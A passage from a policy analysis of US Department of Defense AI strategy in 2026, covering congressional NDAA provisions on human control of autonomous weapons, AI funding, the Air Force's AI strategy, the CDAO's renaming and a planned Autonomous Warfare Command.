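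The yearly review of Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, lets officials respond sooner when tests reveal a new kind of failure, but it also gives them a chance each year to loosen the rules. Normally, the Department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

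### What has Congress already decided?

A statute binds the president and every later Secretary until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress makes most of its military policy in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which also authorizes spending. Separate appropriations acts provide the money.

The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, requires a policy on AI security, common standards for assessing models, and notice to lawmakers when the Department waives its senior review of an autonomous weapon. These legal duties limit the strategy slightly, but none forbids a use of AI or requires a model to pass a test before release.

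### What would the Senate's 2027 bill change?

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the main provisions. They largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its text. The draft would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and list what a system needs to meet it:

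- A human operator can supervise the system, and can intervene or shut it down.
- Fail-safe mechanisms let people take manual control.
- The people in control receive enough data to monitor what it is doing.
- The system keeps a record of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The record could be especially useful after a mistake. If a drone destroyed a civilian truck, investigators could check whether its software had misidentified the truck as a tank or an officer had given the drone the wrong area to search. A similar record from Maven might have helped explain the Minab strike.

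Manual control may be harder to combine with Hegseth's plans. The CDAO wants the drones in Swarm Forge to keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and an operator cannot take over a drone that receives no signal. Designers could make the drones fly home whenever they lose contact, but then an enemy could stop an attack by jamming them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it is enough to set limits before launch, such as a fixed area and a time after which the drone stops attacking.

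The committee also wants a central record of AI failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would fill a gap in the strategy, whose metrics leave out errors. For example, if an Army unit found that its software confused ambulances with military trucks in heavy rain, a Navy unit with the same software could learn of the problem before making the same mistake. The record would work only if units reported their errors, which they might not do if they expected to lose funding.

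The committee would also have the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation check that these systems work in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. Hegseth had already ordered that office to cut about half its staff, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The new tests would be of little use unless Congress also restored some of the money.

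One absolute prohibition in the draft would stop the Department from using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out, so the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

The committee generally supports the strategy's direction. It urges the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and related technology, and it mostly backs the spread of generative AI and agents. It also wants a study of whether using AI makes troops lose essential fighting skills, an idea from Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton.

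Liang reports that the committee's draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the military AI bills introduced by several Democratic senators, including Kelly, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin. The gap in the law on purchased data would therefore probably remain, and Americans would still depend on the Department's internal rules and on whatever its suppliers had negotiated.

The shorter House version would tell the Department to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, with fewer specific demands. A later Secretary could then remove a safeguard by rewriting the directive again, but would have to persuade Congress to remove one under the Senate version.

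### Will those rules become law?

By 5 December 2026, Congress had not finished the 2027 act, mainly for reasons other than its AI rules. The *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, written by the committee's Democrats, presented the committee's bill as a continuation of bipartisan work, but Democrats then turned against the bill because of the war with Iran. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July, and a week later the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill, which made agreement with the Senate harder.

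*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of tense relations between Congress and the Pentagon. But on 3 December John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said the defense act had "come together" and could pass if lawmakers attached it to another bill. He was preparing a package that would also keep the government open after 11 December, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Thune did not say which AI provisions had survived, and the negotiators could easily have replaced the Senate's requirements with the House's milder ones.

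Republicans have a reason to finish quickly, because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January. The new majority could not change the strategy alone, since a bill must also pass the Senate and get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But House committees can call witnesses and demand documents without passing a law. They could ask for the monthly reports on the pace-setting projects and the Barrier Removal Board's list of waivers, which would answer many of the questions the Department has left open.

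### GAO's suggestion

In October, GAO published an audit that found the Responsible AI program understaffed and unfinished. GAO can recommend changes to the Department but cannot order them, so it asked Congress to consider directing the Department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI problems. The Department can agree to a recommendation and still go years without carrying it out. If Congress wrote the recommendations into law with a deadline, officials would have to comply or explain why they had broken the law.

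Both committees had finished their drafts four months before GAO published the audit, so Congress could either have negotiators add the order to the final bill or wait for the 2028 act.

### Who pays for it?

Congress has strengthened the strategy more by funding it than by any other action. Hegseth relies partly on the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave defense about $150 billion. Congress passed that law through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain budget bills by a simple majority. For fiscal year 2027, Trump asked for about $1.15 trillion in the normal budget and another $350 billion through reconciliation, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Almost a quarter of the requested total would therefore depend on a second reconciliation bill.

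Both chambers have largely accepted the first part of the request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, their versions of the bill would authorize about $1.14 trillion for national defense, up 28 percent from $891 billion the year before. The increase covers all of defense, not only AI.

The Senate Appropriations Committee dislikes paying for lasting programs with one-time money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls for "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases". The committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending into the annual budget, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The areas the committee names for extra money include munitions, drones and shipbuilding, but not AI as such.

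The appropriators have a good argument in the case of AI. If the Department builds a data center with one-time money, it still has to pay for electricity, staff and replacement chips every year. Annual funding also gives Congress more control, because lawmakers can cut a program's budget the next year if the Department cannot show that it works. But the committee shares Hegseth's impatience and complains about the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology.

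If Congress passes only a temporary funding bill in December, the Department will generally have to keep spending at the old level and put off new programs. This could delay the large expansion of computing capacity planned under the AI Arsenal, though it would not change the text of the strategy.

### How the Air Force translated the orders

The military services cannot change Hegseth's orders, but their own strategies influence how staff carry out those orders. The Air Force strategy, which also covers the Space Force, makes some of the January orders stronger and others vaguer.

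The biggest change is to the Air Force's Data and AI Board, which the Department of the Air Force wants to move from "risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal". An office that meets an obstacle first asks a new center of experts for help. If the center cannot solve the problem, the case goes to the Air Force board and, if necessary, to Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board. This gives people a way to challenge pointless paperwork. But the strategy describes no equally clear route for someone who thinks a system is going into use too soon, and the Air Force board, which might have heard such a warning, would now focus on removing barriers.

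The Air Force similarly wants testers to produce enough evidence for a quick decision, not an "exhaustive checklist". They must still assess safety continuously and demand more evidence for riskier missions. This is more careful than Hegseth's single deadline for every kind of use. It could work well if the Air Force defines the levels of risk, which the strategy leaves to later guidance.

The Air Force is less strict with suppliers than Hegseth. It will "prioritize" companies whose models it can use for any lawful purpose, whereas Hegseth requires every contract for AI services to include a clause allowing such use. The difference may have little effect, because the Air Force must follow his order anyway. The Air Force also sets no specific deadline for deploying a new model.

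The Air Force lists awareness of the risks of "unintended bias in data and algorithms" among the skills that AI staff need. This closely matches the 2020 ethics principle that seemed most at risk after Hegseth's attack on DEI. At least one service evidently still considers such bias an operational problem.

### A new name for the CDAO

Renaming the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office did not change its mission or powers. Trump defined "super intelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI in the 29 September executive order that led to the renaming, so the term covers the same systems, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

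The office's new name could still mislead people. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but the office also handles ordinary databases and software that recognizes vehicles. A commander who takes the name literally may trust a tool more than its test results justify. The renaming does not otherwise strengthen or limit the January orders.

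### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command would strengthen the strategy much more. He announced it on 30 September, saying it would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star commander. He wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it buy equipment and develop its own forces, as the Army or Navy does. Owen West, who took leave from the Defense Innovation Unit, leads Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command.

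In a memo of 30 November, West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, set the dates that Vincent reported:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces, and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump the choice for first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

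The command could give Swarm Forge the permanent organization it lacks to train people to use what the project develops. A company can demonstrate a good swarm in a week, but the military also needs operators, repair crews, spare parts and a budget for several years. West reports directly to Hegseth, while the CDAO runs Swarm Forge under Emil Michael, so the two groups could buy similar software unless someone divides the work.

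Congress has more influence over the proposed combatant command than over most of the strategy, because creating one requires legislation, as Vincent explains, and the Senate would normally have to confirm a four-star commander. The idea also has support in Congress, where the Senate committee proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command in June, more than three months before Hegseth's announcement. Lawmakers could approve the command on condition that it keeps records of how its weapons choose targets, or reports every serious failure.

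West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably put existing drone units and programs under one official, but he could not give that official powers that the law reserves for others. His successor could also undo the arrangement with another memorandum.
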